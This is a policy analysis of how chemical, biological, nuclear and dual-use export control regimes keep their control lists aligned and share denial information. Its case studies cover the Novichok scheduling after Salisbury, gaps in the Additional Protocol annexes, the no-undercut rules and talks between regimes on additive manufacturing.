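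The supplier groups have no timetable of this kind. They can act within weeks if everyone agrees, but one member can block a change indefinitely.

| List | Who must agree to a change | When the change takes effect | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention schedules | The Council, with no party objecting; otherwise the Conference | 180 days after notification, for all parties | First change in November 2019 |
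| Australia Group lists | All participants | When each government changes its own rules | Updated in 2025 and 2026 |
| Zangger Committee trigger list | All members | When each government applies it | New edition in November 2025 |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group lists | All members | When each government changes its own rules | Changed in 2025 |
| Additional Protocol annexes | The IAEA's Board of Governors, on the advice of an expert group | Four months after the Board's decision, for all states with a protocol | No change by May 2023 |

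The treaty procedures are in some ways stronger on paper, because they bind every party on the same day, whereas a supplier group's decision takes effect for exporters one country at a time. Supplier groups have still changed their lists far more often, because they have fewer members, who mostly share an interest in export control, and a government proposing a new entry doesn't have to win over states that see the lists as a restriction on their own purchases.

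### Novichok: from Salisbury to the schedules

Novichok agents are several families of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed during the Cold War. Western governments knew about them by the 1990s. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020) explain in *Updating the CWC* that these governments did not try to include them in the Chemical Weapons Convention because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and advertising a new class of weapon. The convention's schedules therefore omitted the agents when it opened for signature in 1993. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme, published their structures in 2009, but the schedules did not change for another decade.

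On 4 March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain. The agent also poisoned his daughter and two police officers. On 30 June, in nearby Amesbury, Dawn Sturgess sprayed her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the agent, and she later died. Britain charged two Russian intelligence officers with the attack. Russia denies involvement and denies ever having researched or produced such agents.

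OPCW analysts confirmed the identity of the poison, which was on none of the schedules, in April 2018. On 16 October the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two Novichok families to Schedule 1, which covers chemicals with little or no use except as weapons or ingredients for them. Russia submitted a rival proposal on 29 November. These dates come from the Conference's decisions, reprinted in the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023). Some accounts date the Western proposal to 25 October, when the OPCW issued it as a document.

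Russia's proposal had five parts. The first two covered small subsets of the Western families, and the third covered one more Novichok agent. The fourth covered two families of carbamates, unrelated nerve agents that the United States had researched during the Cold War but never made into weapons. The fifth covered a group of chemicals that some sources had described as alternative Novichok structures.

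The Executive Council recommended the Western proposal on 14 January 2019, exactly 90 days after it was submitted. *Chemical arms group agrees to ban Salisbury attack poison* (Free Malaysia Today, 2019) quotes a Canadian envoy as saying that Russia "dissociated itself from consensus but did not break" it. On 25 February the Council declined to recommend Russia's proposal because members disagreed about whether the last group of chemicals met the criteria for Schedule 1. In April Russia formally objected to the Western proposal, which sent both proposals to the Conference.

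Russia then suggested merging the two texts, but the Western sponsors insisted on separate decisions. The OPCW's staff had also concluded that the disputed group did not meet the criteria, and in September Russia dropped it. On 27 November 2019 the Conference adopted both proposals by consensus. According to OPCW (2020) guidance, the Director-General notified the parties on 10 December, so the new entries took effect on 7 June 2020, about twenty months after the first proposal. Without Russia's objection, the two Western families could have been on the schedule by about October 2019, some eight months earlier. But by the time the entries took effect, Russia had joined a consensus to list the agent that Britain accused it of using.

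After the Conference, the Australia Group's participants met in Bratislava on 6 February 2020. On 28 February, the chair announced that they had agreed to add Novichok precursors, the chemicals from which the agents can be made, to the group's control list. On 17 June, ten days after the treaty change took effect, the United States implemented the decision by adding 24 precursor chemicals to its own control list (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Adds Australia Group Decisions to Commerce Control List*, 2020).

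The Australia Group's additions complemented the treaty amendment by covering trade in precursors, which the amendment had left out. All four new treaty entries are in the part of Schedule 1 that lists finished agents. Hardly anyone would try to export a finished nerve agent openly, but someone might well order its precursors from a chemical supplier.

There is less evidence that the two bodies planned it this way. In its chair's statement, the Australia Group (2020) said its listing "follows and complements" the Conference's decision. Neither of the Conference's decisions mentions the Group, and the Group had no formal part in the treaty procedure. The two bodies acted one after the other, and the coordination came from governments that belonged to both. The three Western sponsors are all members of the Australia Group, so they could pursue the agents in The Hague and the precursors in Bratislava.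 Russia, which had to be persuaded in The Hague, has no vote in the Group.

The Group could have listed the precursors in 2018 without waiting for the treaty, since the OPCW had already identified the poison, but its announcement came nearly two years after the attack. According to WorldECR's *BIS implements Australia Group changes*, the US Commerce Department confirmed that no multilateral control had covered these items before. In the meantime, an exporter would have needed a licence only under national rules or a catch-all control. The chair's statement gives no reason for the delay. A would-be poisoner can learn from a published list which precursors to buy, and participants may have worried less about this once the treaty listed the agents themselves.

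American law links the treaty and the Group more formally. According to the Federation of American Scientists, as a condition of US participation in the convention, the State Department must certify to Congress that the Australia Group remains a viable way to limit the spread of chemical and biological weapons materials. This requirement does nothing to keep the two sets of lists aligned.

### What a ban covers and a list misses

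The Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia on 20 August 2020, just over two months after the new entries took effect. Laboratories in Germany, France and Sweden found a Novichok agent. According to McLeish's *Use of novichok agents*, the OPCW's own analysis found that the agent resembled chemicals in two of the new entries but was not on any schedule.

Costanzi and Koblentz had warned about this kind of gap four months earlier. The two Western entries each cover a family of thousands of compounds, because they allow carbon chains of up to ten atoms at several points on the molecule. The separate Novichok entry that Russia proposed covers only one compound, which a chemist could alter slightly to make an unlisted one. Costanzi and Koblentz therefore recommended extending that entry to the compound's whole family and adding another family that Mirzayanov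 had described.

The poison used on Navalny was still illegal, because the convention bans toxic chemicals according to their intended use, whether or not they are on its schedules (the general-purpose criterion). The Salisbury agent had also been banned all along, so headlines about the OPCW adding Novichok to a "banned list" were misleading.

Listing a chemical adds routine scrutiny. A state that runs a small production facility for a Schedule 1 chemical, for instance to test protective equipment, has to describe the facility to the OPCW, declare its planned activities each year and admit inspectors. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams of such chemicals a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes are exempt. None of these duties apply to an unlisted agent, so inspectors have no declaration to check and must learn of the agent from intelligence or from tests of a victim's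 blood. The duties also cover only facilities that still exist. Costanzi and Koblentz note that Russia would not have had to declare the laboratory at Shikhany, where former Soviet chemists say they developed Novichoks, if it had demolished the building before June 2020.

The general-purpose criterion gives a customs officer nothing to check, as the thiodiglycol example showed, and the broad definition of precursors makes this problem worse. The Chemical Weapons Convention counts as a precursor any reactant used at any stage in making a toxic chemical, by any method. Read literally, this covers acids, alcohols and other materials that are shipped across borders in bulk.

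Even the treaty's list is not much help at a border. Companies and customs services usually identify a chemical by its CAS number, a unique code in a commercial registry. Both Western entries carry the note "No known CAS Number", because each describes a structural pattern and most of the compounds that fit it have probably never been made. Checking whether an entry covers a compound therefore takes a chemist who knows the compound's structure, and a customs officer cannot do it from an invoice.

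The Australia Group's precursor list is easier to use because it names individual chemicals, which are easy to recognise. But 24 named precursors cannot include every ingredient for thousands of possible agents, and a named chemical is easy to avoid by using an unlisted variant. An entry that covers a whole family of chemicals catches such variants but takes expertise to apply. Software that compares chemical structures could help, provided the exporter has declared the structure honestly.

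### Ricin, saxitoxin and the line between chemistry and biology

Ricin is a protein from castor beans. Certain marine algae produce saxitoxin, a much smaller molecule that can build up in shellfish. Living things make both, so they are toxins under the Biological Weapons Convention. Both also harm people through chemical action, which makes them toxic chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Both are on that convention's Schedule 1. The Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog adds Novichok to banned list* (2019) notes that ricin appears there alongside sarin and sulfur mustard.

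The two bans do not conflict, since making ricin for a weapon violates both. The OPCW can inspect a declared ricin facility, but the biological convention has no inspectorate, so ricin is routinely verified internationally only because negotiators also put it on the chemical schedule. Botulinum toxin is far more poisonous than ricin, and both conventions ban it as a weapon, but it is not on the schedules, so its producers have no Schedule 1 declarations to make.

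The Australia Group covers both chemical and biological weapons, so it can control a toxin without first deciding which convention matters more. Its list of human and animal pathogens and toxins includes ricin and saxitoxin. A company exporting ricin therefore looks for it on a biological list, even though the inspectors who might visit the producer work for a chemical weapons organisation.

Chemists used to make chemicals in reactors while biologists grew organisms in fermenters, and the few toxins that fell in between were a manageable exception. That separation is weakening, a trend specialists call convergence. Chemists can assemble some toxins and other biological molecules without the organisms that produce them in nature, and engineered microbes and enzymes can make chemicals that once required a chemical plant.

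The treaties' definitions handle this fairly well. The chemical convention covers toxic chemicals regardless of origin or method of production, and the biological convention covers toxins on similar terms. The verification rules are more difficult to apply. The chemical convention requires some plants to declare unscheduled organic chemicals that they produce "by synthesis", and its parties have debated whether that phrase includes production by living cells. If it does not, a firm could stop declaring a chemical by switching from chemical synthesis to fermentation.

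Equipment lists face a similar problem. The Australia Group describes many chemical reactors and pumps partly by their corrosion-resistant materials, because the traditional routes to nerve agents involve harsh chemicals. Enzymes generally work in mild, watery conditions, so a producer who used them might not need a listed reactor, and might also manage with a vessel that doesn't meet the list's criteria for fermenters.

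A single group for both fields makes such problems easier to notice. In February 2020 the Australia Group dealt with chemical and biological items in the same round, and the resulting US rule covered both the new precursors and single-use cultivation chambers (disposable vessels for growing cells). Convergence and "novel production of chemicals" were on the agenda of the Australia Group (2025) plenary in Sydney and again in Paris in June 2026, where officials from both conventions spoke. The Group's published statements do not show which list changes, if any, came out of those discussions. Even if participants agree on a new entry, they cannot change what the OPCW inspects or give the biological convention inspectors.

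### Two matching trigger lists and an annex from the 1990s

The nuclear lists show that separate bodies can keep their control lists aligned for decades. The Zangger Committee interprets the export rule in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group sets stricter conditions, but their trigger lists are nearly the same. The main difference is that the Nuclear Suppliers Group also covers equipment for processing source material, such as natural uranium (Goodman and Stern 2023, *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol*). Brockmann notes that the Zangger Committee now maintains its list mainly by harmonizing it with the group's.

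This works because the two bodies share many members, both decide by consensus, and neither needs anyone else's permission. NTI's *Zangger Committee* explains that once the committee agrees on a change, it only has to inform the IAEA. The committee's chair signed the latest edition on 13 November 2025, and the agency published it eight days later, according to the IAEA's *Communication dated 13 November 2025 received from the Permanent Mission of Denmark* (2025).

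Annex II of the Additional Protocol started from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's trigger list. After inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme in the early 1990s, the IAEA wanted reports on trade in nuclear equipment as well as nuclear material. In 1993 its secretariat proposed a voluntary reporting scheme that would use the trigger list "as amended from time to time", so any change the suppliers made would have applied automatically. The Board of Governors accepted the list "for reasons of convenience only" and kept the power to approve any amendments.

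That decision had a sound political reason: many IAEA members do not belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and automatic updating would have let an outside group rewrite their reporting duties. But it also separated the list from the experts who kept it current. The Board updated the voluntary scheme in 1994 and 1996. In May 1997 it approved the Model Additional Protocol, the template for each state's agreement, with essentially the same list as Annex II. Negotiators spent little time on the list because suppliers had already argued over the wording at length.

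The protocol's drafters expected the annexes to be revised. Under a simplified procedure, the Board sets up a working group open to experts from every member state, considers its advice and adopts the change. The new text then applies to every state with a protocol, without fresh ratification. Nobody had used this procedure by May 2023. A committee that the Board created in 2005 considered a review of the annexes, but it ended two years later without agreeing on any recommendations. No amendment has been publicly announced since 2023, so the annexes appear to be the same as in 1997.

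Meanwhile, the Nuclear Suppliers Group kept adding to its trigger list. *Considerations of the Model Additional Protocol Annexes* (Sevini, Rockwood and colleagues, 2023) lists ten additions that Annex II lacks.

| Added to the trigger list | Items missing from Annex II |
|---|---|
| 1997 | Reactor internals; heat exchangers; neutron detectors; complete systems for upgrading heavy water |
| 2000 | Systems for converting uranium dioxide to uranium tetrachloride |
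| 2007 | Special shut-off and control valves for enrichment plants |
| 2013 | External thermal shields for reactors; neutron measurement systems for reprocessing; stations that turn uranium gas into liquid or solid; ammonia converters for heavy water production |

The mismatch has probably grown, because the Nuclear Suppliers Group revised the trigger list again in July 2023 (*NSG Part 1 & 2 Control Lists Updated*, 2023).

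Suppose a company sells control valves for a centrifuge plant. The suppliers' guidelines require its government to license the sale and obtain assurances that safeguards will apply. If the company had sold centrifuge rotors, which are listed in Annex II of the protocol, its government would also have to tell the IAEA the item, quantity, export date and intended place of use. The agency could then ask the importing state to confirm the delivery. The protocol doesn't require this report for the valves unless another entry covers them.

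Uranium tetrachloride is a particularly awkward omission. It is the feed material for electromagnetic isotope separation, an enrichment method that Iraq had pursued in secret. Mayhew (2023) points out in *The Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* that Annex II covers much of the separation equipment but not the systems that make the feed.

Some gaps date from 1997. Annex II exempts reactors designed to produce no more than 100 grams of plutonium a year. Mayhew (2022), in *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol*, observes that this exemption may also cover reactors running on thorium, which breeds fissile uranium instead of plutonium. Annex II covers equipment but not technology, so if an engineer emails the design of a listed component to a foreign customer, the suppliers' guidelines apply but the sender's government has no export to report.

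These omissions affect what the IAEA knows more than what suppliers control. The agency's analysts compare exporters' reports with importers' declarations to find inconsistencies. Goodman and Stern write that such reports have helped establish when certain nuclear activities started or stopped, and that some of these timelines contradicted what the agency had been told. The reports are especially useful for a country without an Additional Protocol, since a supplier that has one may report a sale that the buyer doesn't mention. Analysts can also use public trade data and voluntary reports. By 2022, 35 states and the EU had signed up to the voluntary scheme, but few had sent anything.

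The Nuclear Suppliers Group also relies on the protocol. Under its guidelines, reproduced by the Turkish research centre EDAM (2012), suppliers should transfer enrichment and reprocessing technology only to states that have an Additional Protocol in force or, until they do, suitable regional arrangements. Suppliers therefore treat the protocol as a mark of openness, although a buyer can meet the condition and still receive newer trigger-list equipment that nobody has to report.

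Copying the current trigger list into Annex II would be the easiest fix, which Sevini and colleagues call "relatively low-hanging fruit". Mayhew argues that the annex should not simply follow the suppliers, because its purpose is to inform inspectors, not to control trade. On that view, experts might add dual-use items that suppliers treat separately, or drop nuclear-grade graphite if reports about it no longer help. Some states may resist any update because they fear having to change their national laws. Either member states or the IAEA secretariat could start the process, but Sevini and colleagues found that each would prefer the other to go first.

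## How regimes share information about threats

Governments in the four regimes mostly tell each other about exports they stopped, whereas the reports states send to the IAEA under the Additional Protocol cover exports that went ahead. Regime members also exchange their agencies' information on suspicious buyers, their experts' views of new technologies, and advice on catching and prosecuting smugglers. Some of this information passes between regimes far more easily than the rest.

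| Information | Who usually sees it | How it can reach another regime |
|---|---|---|
| Licence denials | All members of the regime that receives the notice | The refusing government notifies the other regime as well |
| Detected procurement attempts | Members, or only a few trusted ones | A government in both regimes uses it, or passes it on privately |
| Technical assessments of a new technology | Members' technical experts | Experts from the two regimes meet |
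| Guidance on enforcement | Members, and everyone if the regime publishes it | Anyone can read what is published |

Guidance is the easiest information to share because advice on how to audit an exporter seldom identifies a buyer or an intelligence source. Still, the regimes differ in how much they publish. Wassenaar has 25 best-practice documents on its website, whereas by 2019 the Nuclear Suppliers Group had published only three papers on national practice and kept other guidance for its members. Past cases are more sensitive. In the Australia Group, customs officers, prosecutors and intelligence officers discuss past cases at a closed meeting called the Enforcement Exchange, which Brockmann describes in the 2025 study.

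The Australia Group's technical experts also have their own meeting, which the Group used to convene only when an agenda called for it but has since made permanent. Experts can discuss how a new technology works without naming any buyer, so their assessments are fairly easy to share. However, a government whose companies lead in a technology may not want competitors to know how advanced those companies are.

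Governments guard information about procurement attempts most closely. It can include the names of front companies, the way a buyer forged an end-use certificate, or the bank that handled the payment. Wassenaar's secretariat lists brokers, sensitive end users and weapons projects of concern among the subjects that members may raise. But no regime requires its members to disclose all their relevant intelligence, and Brockmann found that they often share it only with close partners. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, for example, have an intelligence-sharing arrangement called the "Five Eyes". A member with a small intelligence service and no such partners may know little beyond what its own customs officers can find out.

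States outside a regime usually know less still. Even the Australia Group's formal adherents don't attend the meetings where participants discuss who is trying to buy the listed items. The Group's guidelines do allow governments to exchange information "as necessary and appropriate" with others that apply the same rules. In practice, Kazakhstan, an adherent, has received briefings on list changes, invitations to outreach meetings and help with applying the guidelines.

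### Refusals and the rule against undercutting

A buyer who fails to get a licence in one country can place the same order in another. To prevent this, the Australia Group, the MTCR and the Nuclear Suppliers Group combine denial notifications with a no-undercut rule, which requires members to consult the government that refused the licence. The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) set out the terms of its version.

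1. France, say, refuses to license a corrosion-resistant chemical reactor for a trading company, and notifies the Group.
2. The company orders a similar reactor from a Japanese manufacturer, which applies to its own government for a licence.
3. Japanese officials compare the application with the denials on file. They look for an "essentially identical" export, which for equipment means the same or similar specifications and performance, and the same consignee.
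4. If they find a match, they consult France before granting the licence.
5. Japan makes its own decision, and can still approve the sale.

The duty to consult ends when the French denial expires or France withdraws it.

A buyer can get round the rule by ordering through a new company, because the consignee will no longer match. The rule also excludes refusals under catch-all controls, although the guidelines encourage participants to share them. This exclusion matters because catch-all refusals concern unlisted items, so the second government may have no other reason to look at the order.

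The rule also depends on governments reporting their refusals promptly. There is little public evidence on whether they do, because the notices are confidential. The most detailed account is an old report, *Nonproliferation* (2002), by the General Accounting Office, which audited the US government for Congress. The auditors counted 951 denial notifications across the four regimes, 66 percent of them from three countries. Depending on the regime, between 45 and 65 percent of members had never reported a denial.

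Some of those members may have had nothing to report, because they received few applications or refused none. Others refused exports without leaving a record. Officials in Australia, France and Japan sometimes discouraged companies from applying when they expected to refuse the licence, so there was no formal denial to report and other members received no warning about the buyer.

Even reported denials could arrive late. In 2002 the Nuclear Suppliers Group's electronic system distributed a notice in two days on average, while the Australia Group delivered paper copies weekly and the MTCR monthly. The chair of one regime told the auditors that a month was more than enough for a buyer to find another source. When the auditors asked the State Department for documents from the two regimes with electronic systems, officials found them in minutes. Finding the equivalent MTCR and Australia Group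 papers took six months because staff had to search through filing drawers. Secure electronic systems have since solved some of these problems, according to Brockmann.

They have not made the no-undercut pledge easier to check. If Japan licensed the reactor without consulting France, France would probably not find out, because members of these three regimes report refusals but not approvals. In May 2002 the United States proposed that members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group also report approvals, but some worried about revealing commercial information. A State Department official told the auditors that reporting approvals wasn't necessary, because members policed themselves and the policy rested on trust. In 2019 Wassenaar was still the only regime that collected information on approved exports.

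### What Wassenaar and the EU do differently

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement do not have to consult each other before approving a sale that another member has refused. Under the arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), one member's refusal does not oblige the others to refuse. A member that approves an essentially identical transaction within three years of another's refusal must notify all the others within 60 days, and preferably within 30. This notification rule applies only to items on the "sensitive" and "very sensitive" lists. In 2002, more than three quarters of the dual-use items were on neither list. For items on neither list, members report refusals in summary form twice a year and do not have to notify the others when they approve a sale that another member has refused.

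The notice therefore comes too late to stop the sale, but it leaves a record, which the other regimes' rule does not. Wassenaar's members also report every six months on the major conventional arms and the most sensitive dual-use items they have supplied to states outside the arrangement. These reports fit the arrangement's purpose because an excessive build-up of arms consists of sales that governments approved, so members could not detect one from refusals alone.

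The records have been less useful than they could be. American officials told GAO that reports of approved sales were too aggregated to show who had bought what, or whether a sale had undercut another member's refusal. Reports on semiconductor manufacturing equipment, for instance, lacked the detail needed to judge what the machines could do. GAO also calculated that members submitted denial notices on time only about 36 percent of the time, although Wassenaar's secretariat objected that its database was still incomplete.

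The European Union's Dual-Use Regulation makes consultation a legal duty among the 27 member states. A licensing authority must check whether another member state has refused an essentially identical transaction and, if so, consult that state. It can still grant the licence, but must then explain its decision to the other member states and the Commission. Authorities exchange this information through a secure electronic system.

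Because the EU's control list combines those of all four regimes, the refusals that EU members report to each other can also reach countries outside the regime that listed the item. Cyprus is the only EU member outside Wassenaar. If Germany refuses to export a machine that only Wassenaar lists, Cypriot officials won't receive Wassenaar's notice, but they can learn of the refusal through the EU.

### A refused buyer tries another supplier

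Suppose a trading company in a country outside all four regimes orders a lathe from a German manufacturer. The lathe, like Lathe A in the earlier comparison of machine tools, falls under Wassenaar's entry but not the nuclear group's. German officials suspect the company is buying it for an artillery factory and refuse the licence. Germany reports the refusal to Wassenaar's 41 other members.

The company then approaches a Chinese manufacturer that sells a similar lathe. China belongs only to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so it receives no notice from Wassenaar. The nuclear group's no-undercut rule does not apply either, because the lathe is not on its list. China may require a licence under its own law, but its officials would have to assess the buyer without knowing that Germany had turned it down. If they approved the sale, neither government would have broken a commitment to the other.

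The result is less certain if the company orders a precise five-axis milling machine that both regimes list. Germany could notify both regimes that it refused the sale, and China would then be committed to consulting Germany before approving it. But Germany might consider the refusal irrelevant to the nuclear group because it was worried about artillery.

The United States once used similar reasoning. From 1996 it denied 27 licences to export items on the Australia Group's list to destinations including China, India and Syria, and reported none of the denials to the Group. Fifteen involved chemicals that could serve as precursors for toxic agents. The State Department argued that it had no duty to report these denials because the reasons for them had nothing to do with chemical or biological weapons. The Group's secretariat disagreed, and told GAO that members should report every refusal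 of an item on its list, even if another regime also controls it.

The secretariat's reading gives better protection. A licensing officer in a second country needs to know that another government distrusts the buyer, and can ask why during consultation. The State Department itself accepted that sharing such information was valuable, but could not explain why it had not shared the 27 denials through the Group's general information exchange.

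If the second supplier were Russian, its government would be entitled to both the Wassenaar notice and any notice Germany sent to the nuclear group, because Russia belongs to both regimes. The two systems would remain separate, but one licensing office could check an application against both sets of notices. This is probably how information about most refusals passes between regimes among the thirty states that belong to all four. It works only if officials who receive one regime's notices share them with colleagues who handle the other's items.

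Germany could also warn China directly through its embassy, but it would then have to disclose its suspicion, and perhaps hint at how it arose, to a government it may regard as a competitor.

### Five ways to talk across regimes

People need to discuss technical assessments and control parameters to compare them, so a notice is not enough. The 2019 SIPRI study identified five formats for these discussions, beginning with talks inside a single government. Regular meetings between a large state's separate delegations can reveal that two regimes are discussing the same machine. Brockmann also suggests putting one senior official in charge of the technical delegations to several regimes. Small states find it easier to coordinate because fewer people are involved, but they often rely on embassy staff or ministry officials without technical training and may need a university or another government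 to explain the technology.

Delegations also talk privately in pairs or in small groups of like-minded states. This is the quickest way to reach another country's experts, and it lets officials explore a compromise or find out how others are likely to vote before a formal meeting. These talks rely heavily on relationships that delegates have built over years of attending the same meetings, so the groups are hard for newcomers to join, and a delegation may lose a useful contact when one official changes jobs.

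Regional coordination is the third format, and in 2019 only the EU practised it to any real extent. Delegates from EU states meet before each regime meeting to discuss the agenda and align their positions. In Brussels, a Council working party deals mainly with policy, while a coordination group chaired by the Commission deals with how member states apply the rules. The officials who attend the working party often differ from those who represent their countries in the regimes, so the two groups also have to brief each other.

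Research institutes and universities organise workshops at which officials speak unofficially with engineers, academics and company representatives. Diplomats call these "track 1.5" meetings because they fall between official talks (track 1) and talks among outside experts (track 2). They rarely lead directly to a change in a regime's rules, but participants can raise subjects that are too controversial for a formal agenda. Delegates told Brockmann that too few of these workshops dealt with the technical questions before the regimes. SIPRI organises such workshops, so it has some interest in recommending more of them, but the delegates had noticed the shortage themselves.

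The most formal of the five is inter-regime dialogue, in which delegates from two or more regimes meet to discuss a defined topic. The members of each regime must first agree by consensus on a mandate and on their position on the main issues. A chair, another member or a secretariat then volunteers to organise and host the meeting. The delegations are small and talk informally, and they cannot take decisions for their regimes or make binding agreements.

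After the meeting, each delegation reports to its own regime, where technical experts and policy officials discuss the results. Any change to a control list must still go through the regime's usual procedure. A single member can therefore stop the process, either before the meeting by withholding consent to the mandate or afterwards by opposing the list change.

The talks can also fail if a regime gives its delegates too narrow a mandate, because they may then only be able to read out a prepared presentation. Brockmann recommends that the regimes compare their mandates in advance, agree on what delegates may disclose and choose a topic that experts can discuss without touching on major political disputes. By 2019 the MTCR's technical experts had developed a more formal procedure for arranging such meetings, so that they would not have to work out a new one each time.

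Members have long seen the value of such talks. In 1999 the MTCR and the Nuclear Suppliers Group discussed holding joint seminars and harmonizing their technical parameters, terms and definitions. But dialogues have remained rare. Most have been between Wassenaar and either the MTCR or the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Wassenaar has met with Nuclear Suppliers Group experts to discuss lasers and machine tools. The Australia Group has seldom taken part, because a state that belongs to the other three regimes objected.

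### Additive manufacturing: talks first, controls later

Additive manufacturing, or 3D printing, builds objects in layers. Manufacturers use it to make medical implants and aircraft parts, but a printer that works with high-performance metals may also be able to make missile components. Both the MTCR and Wassenaar therefore had reason to consider controls.

Technical experts from the two regimes held a series of meetings on how the technology was developing, what risks it posed and how governments might control it. They had many competing proposals to consider and no agreed technical standard for separating the few printers of concern from the many in ordinary use. Investment in the industry was growing quickly, so a badly chosen threshold could have subjected a large amount of harmless trade to controls.

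The talks had not led to any new list entries by December 2019, but Brockmann considered them a particularly good example of coordination because they had helped prevent the regimes from introducing conflicting or overlapping controls. Several governments valued the chance to explain their concerns about particular proposals.

Discussing threats early plausibly helps regimes avoid conflicting controls. In the machine tool talks, each group already had a measure to defend, whereas the experts on 3D printing could hear objections before either regime had committed to one. But the benefit is hard to prove, because regimes may avoid conflicting controls simply by adopting none, and the evidence comes largely from interviews with delegates.

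Five years later, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added a control on technologies for producing the metal alloy powders used in high-performance additive manufacturing, according to the *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024). Because the new entry controls the know-how for making the powder, officials do not need to decide which printers are dangerous.

The EU update of September 2026 also introduced controls on additive manufacturing equipment for energetic materials, such as explosives and propellants, The Brussels Times reported. This entry identifies a printer by the material it works with, which avoids some of the difficulty of measuring its performance. The update includes the regimes' 2025 decisions and other commitments that EU governments accepted within Wassenaar. The printer entry may be one of those other commitments. The Wassenaar Arrangement's public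 summary of its 2025 list changes mentions lasers, cameras and ceramic composites, among other items, but no printers.

Public evidence does not show that either control came from the earlier talks. Solid rocket propellant is an energetic material, so a machine that prints it should be as relevant to the MTCR as to Wassenaar. Yet the EU update implemented 2025 decisions from other regimes but none from the MTCR.

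### Contacts with other regimes and treaty bodies

Wassenaar is now in routine informal contact with the MTCR and the Nuclear Suppliers Group on technical matters, and its 2024 and 2025 plenary statements describe this contact in identical words. The discussions concern what the control lists should cover. Neither statement mentions contact with the Australia Group, or any exchange of export denials or intelligence about buyers.

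The Australia Group's recent contacts have been with treaty bodies. At its June 2026 plenary in Paris, an OPCW official described the organisation's work in Syria, and a researcher from the OPCW laboratory presented the OPCW's centre for chemistry and technology. The head of the Biological Weapons Convention's support unit reported on two mechanisms the convention's parties are negotiating, one for international cooperation and assistance and the other for reviewing science and technology. Participants also discussed emerging technologies, including artificial intelligence, among themselves.

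Such briefings help licensing officials understand what inspectors are finding and what treaty members are likely to agree on. Export control regimes share less information with treaty bodies. The Australia Group publishes its lists and a statement after each plenary, but its denial notices remain confidential. An OPCW inspector who wanted to compare a country's chemical declarations with the purchases suppliers had refused would need a member government to provide the information.

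Wassenaar has also offered its published material to parties to the Arms Trade Treaty. In *General Debate Statement* (2026), delivered at the parties' conference in Geneva that August, Molnár, the head of Wassenaar's secretariat, recommended Wassenaar's munitions list as a template for national control lists. The list has 22 categories, including small arms and ammunition. Molnár also pointed to Wassenaar's best-practice documents and invited governments to request help through the treaty's secretariat.

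The offer came just after a working group of the treaty had recommended further discussion of national control lists and suggested an informal group that could take the regimes' lists into account. A government that adopted Wassenaar's munitions list would describe weapons in the same terms as many of the largest exporters, which would make it easier to compare licences. Adopting the list would not give it access to Wassenaar's notices of refusals and approvals. Wassenaar also holds regular discussions with 45 partner countries outside the arrangement, and in 2025 it gave non-members a technical briefing on recent list changes.

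The 1540 Committee reaches more governments than any of these bodies. The Security Council created it to monitor how states carry out Resolution 1540. The Council asks all UN members to report the laws and enforcement measures they have adopted. The committee's experts summarise this information in a matrix, a standard form that records which required measures a country has in place. The committee publishes the approved matrices, keeps a directory of national contact points and passes requests for assistance to governments and organisations that have offered help.

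A matrix can show, for example, whether a country has laws on brokers or on goods in transit, and so help a regime decide which governments to approach. Brockmann cites the matrices in naming the Philippines and Singapore as states whose export controls are advanced enough for them to adhere to the Australia Group's guidelines or apply to join. Training programmes under the resolution use the regimes' published guidance, so advice written for members reaches officials in non-member states.

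The committee does not run a system for sharing denial notifications or intelligence about particular buyers. A country outside the regimes can therefore adopt their lists, train its officials with their guidance and report fully to the committee. It may still license a sale that several regime members have refused, because none of them has told it about the buyer.

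## Why regimes find it hard to work together

Regime members share intelligence and notices of refused sales in confidence, which is usually why a government tells outsiders nothing about a sale it has refused. This secrecy protects sources, but it also keeps warnings from reaching other regimes. Delegates told Brockmann that secrecy, together with the regimes' different memberships, was the main obstacle to closer cooperation. Other obstacles include how regimes make decisions, choose their chairs and staff their meetings, and an older dispute about whether a group of suppliers should set the rules at all.

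### Information that reaches the wrong members

Brockmann lists the risk of information reaching non-members among the main reasons why governments object to talks between regimes. Suppose experts from the Nuclear Suppliers Group and Wassenaar meet to compare their entries on lasers. China and Brazil belong to the nuclear group but not to Wassenaar, and India belongs to Wassenaar but not to the nuclear group. Inviting only officials whose governments belong to both would not remove the risk, because each delegation reports to its regime's full membership afterwards. China could still learn what Wassenaar's experts disclosed, and India could learn what the nuclear group's experts disclosed.

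A state outside both regimes can also make it harder for them to work together. Wassenaar and the MTCR both cover military drones. China belongs to neither, though it had declared that it followed the MTCR's guidelines. Controversy over its large drone exports stifled cooperation between the two regimes on the subject.

Secrecy is a good reason to keep intelligence out of joint meetings, but it is a poor reason to refuse to discuss control parameters, because experts can do much of that work without secret information. The Wassenaar Arrangement and the Nuclear Suppliers Group publish their control lists, and anyone can buy the ISO test code for machine tools. Experts can compare two ways of measuring a lathe without naming any buyers. The two groups did hold talks on machine tools and lasers, even though China belonged to only one of them.

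Even identical memberships would not guarantee agreement. Brockmann warns that like-minded states do not necessarily decide easily. Participants in the Australia Group and EU member states often struggle to agree on new members or entirely new list entries.

### One refusal is enough

The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement can hold formal talks only after each regime's members approve a mandate. That requires the agreement of all 48 governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group and all 42 in Wassenaar, so any one of them can block the talks.

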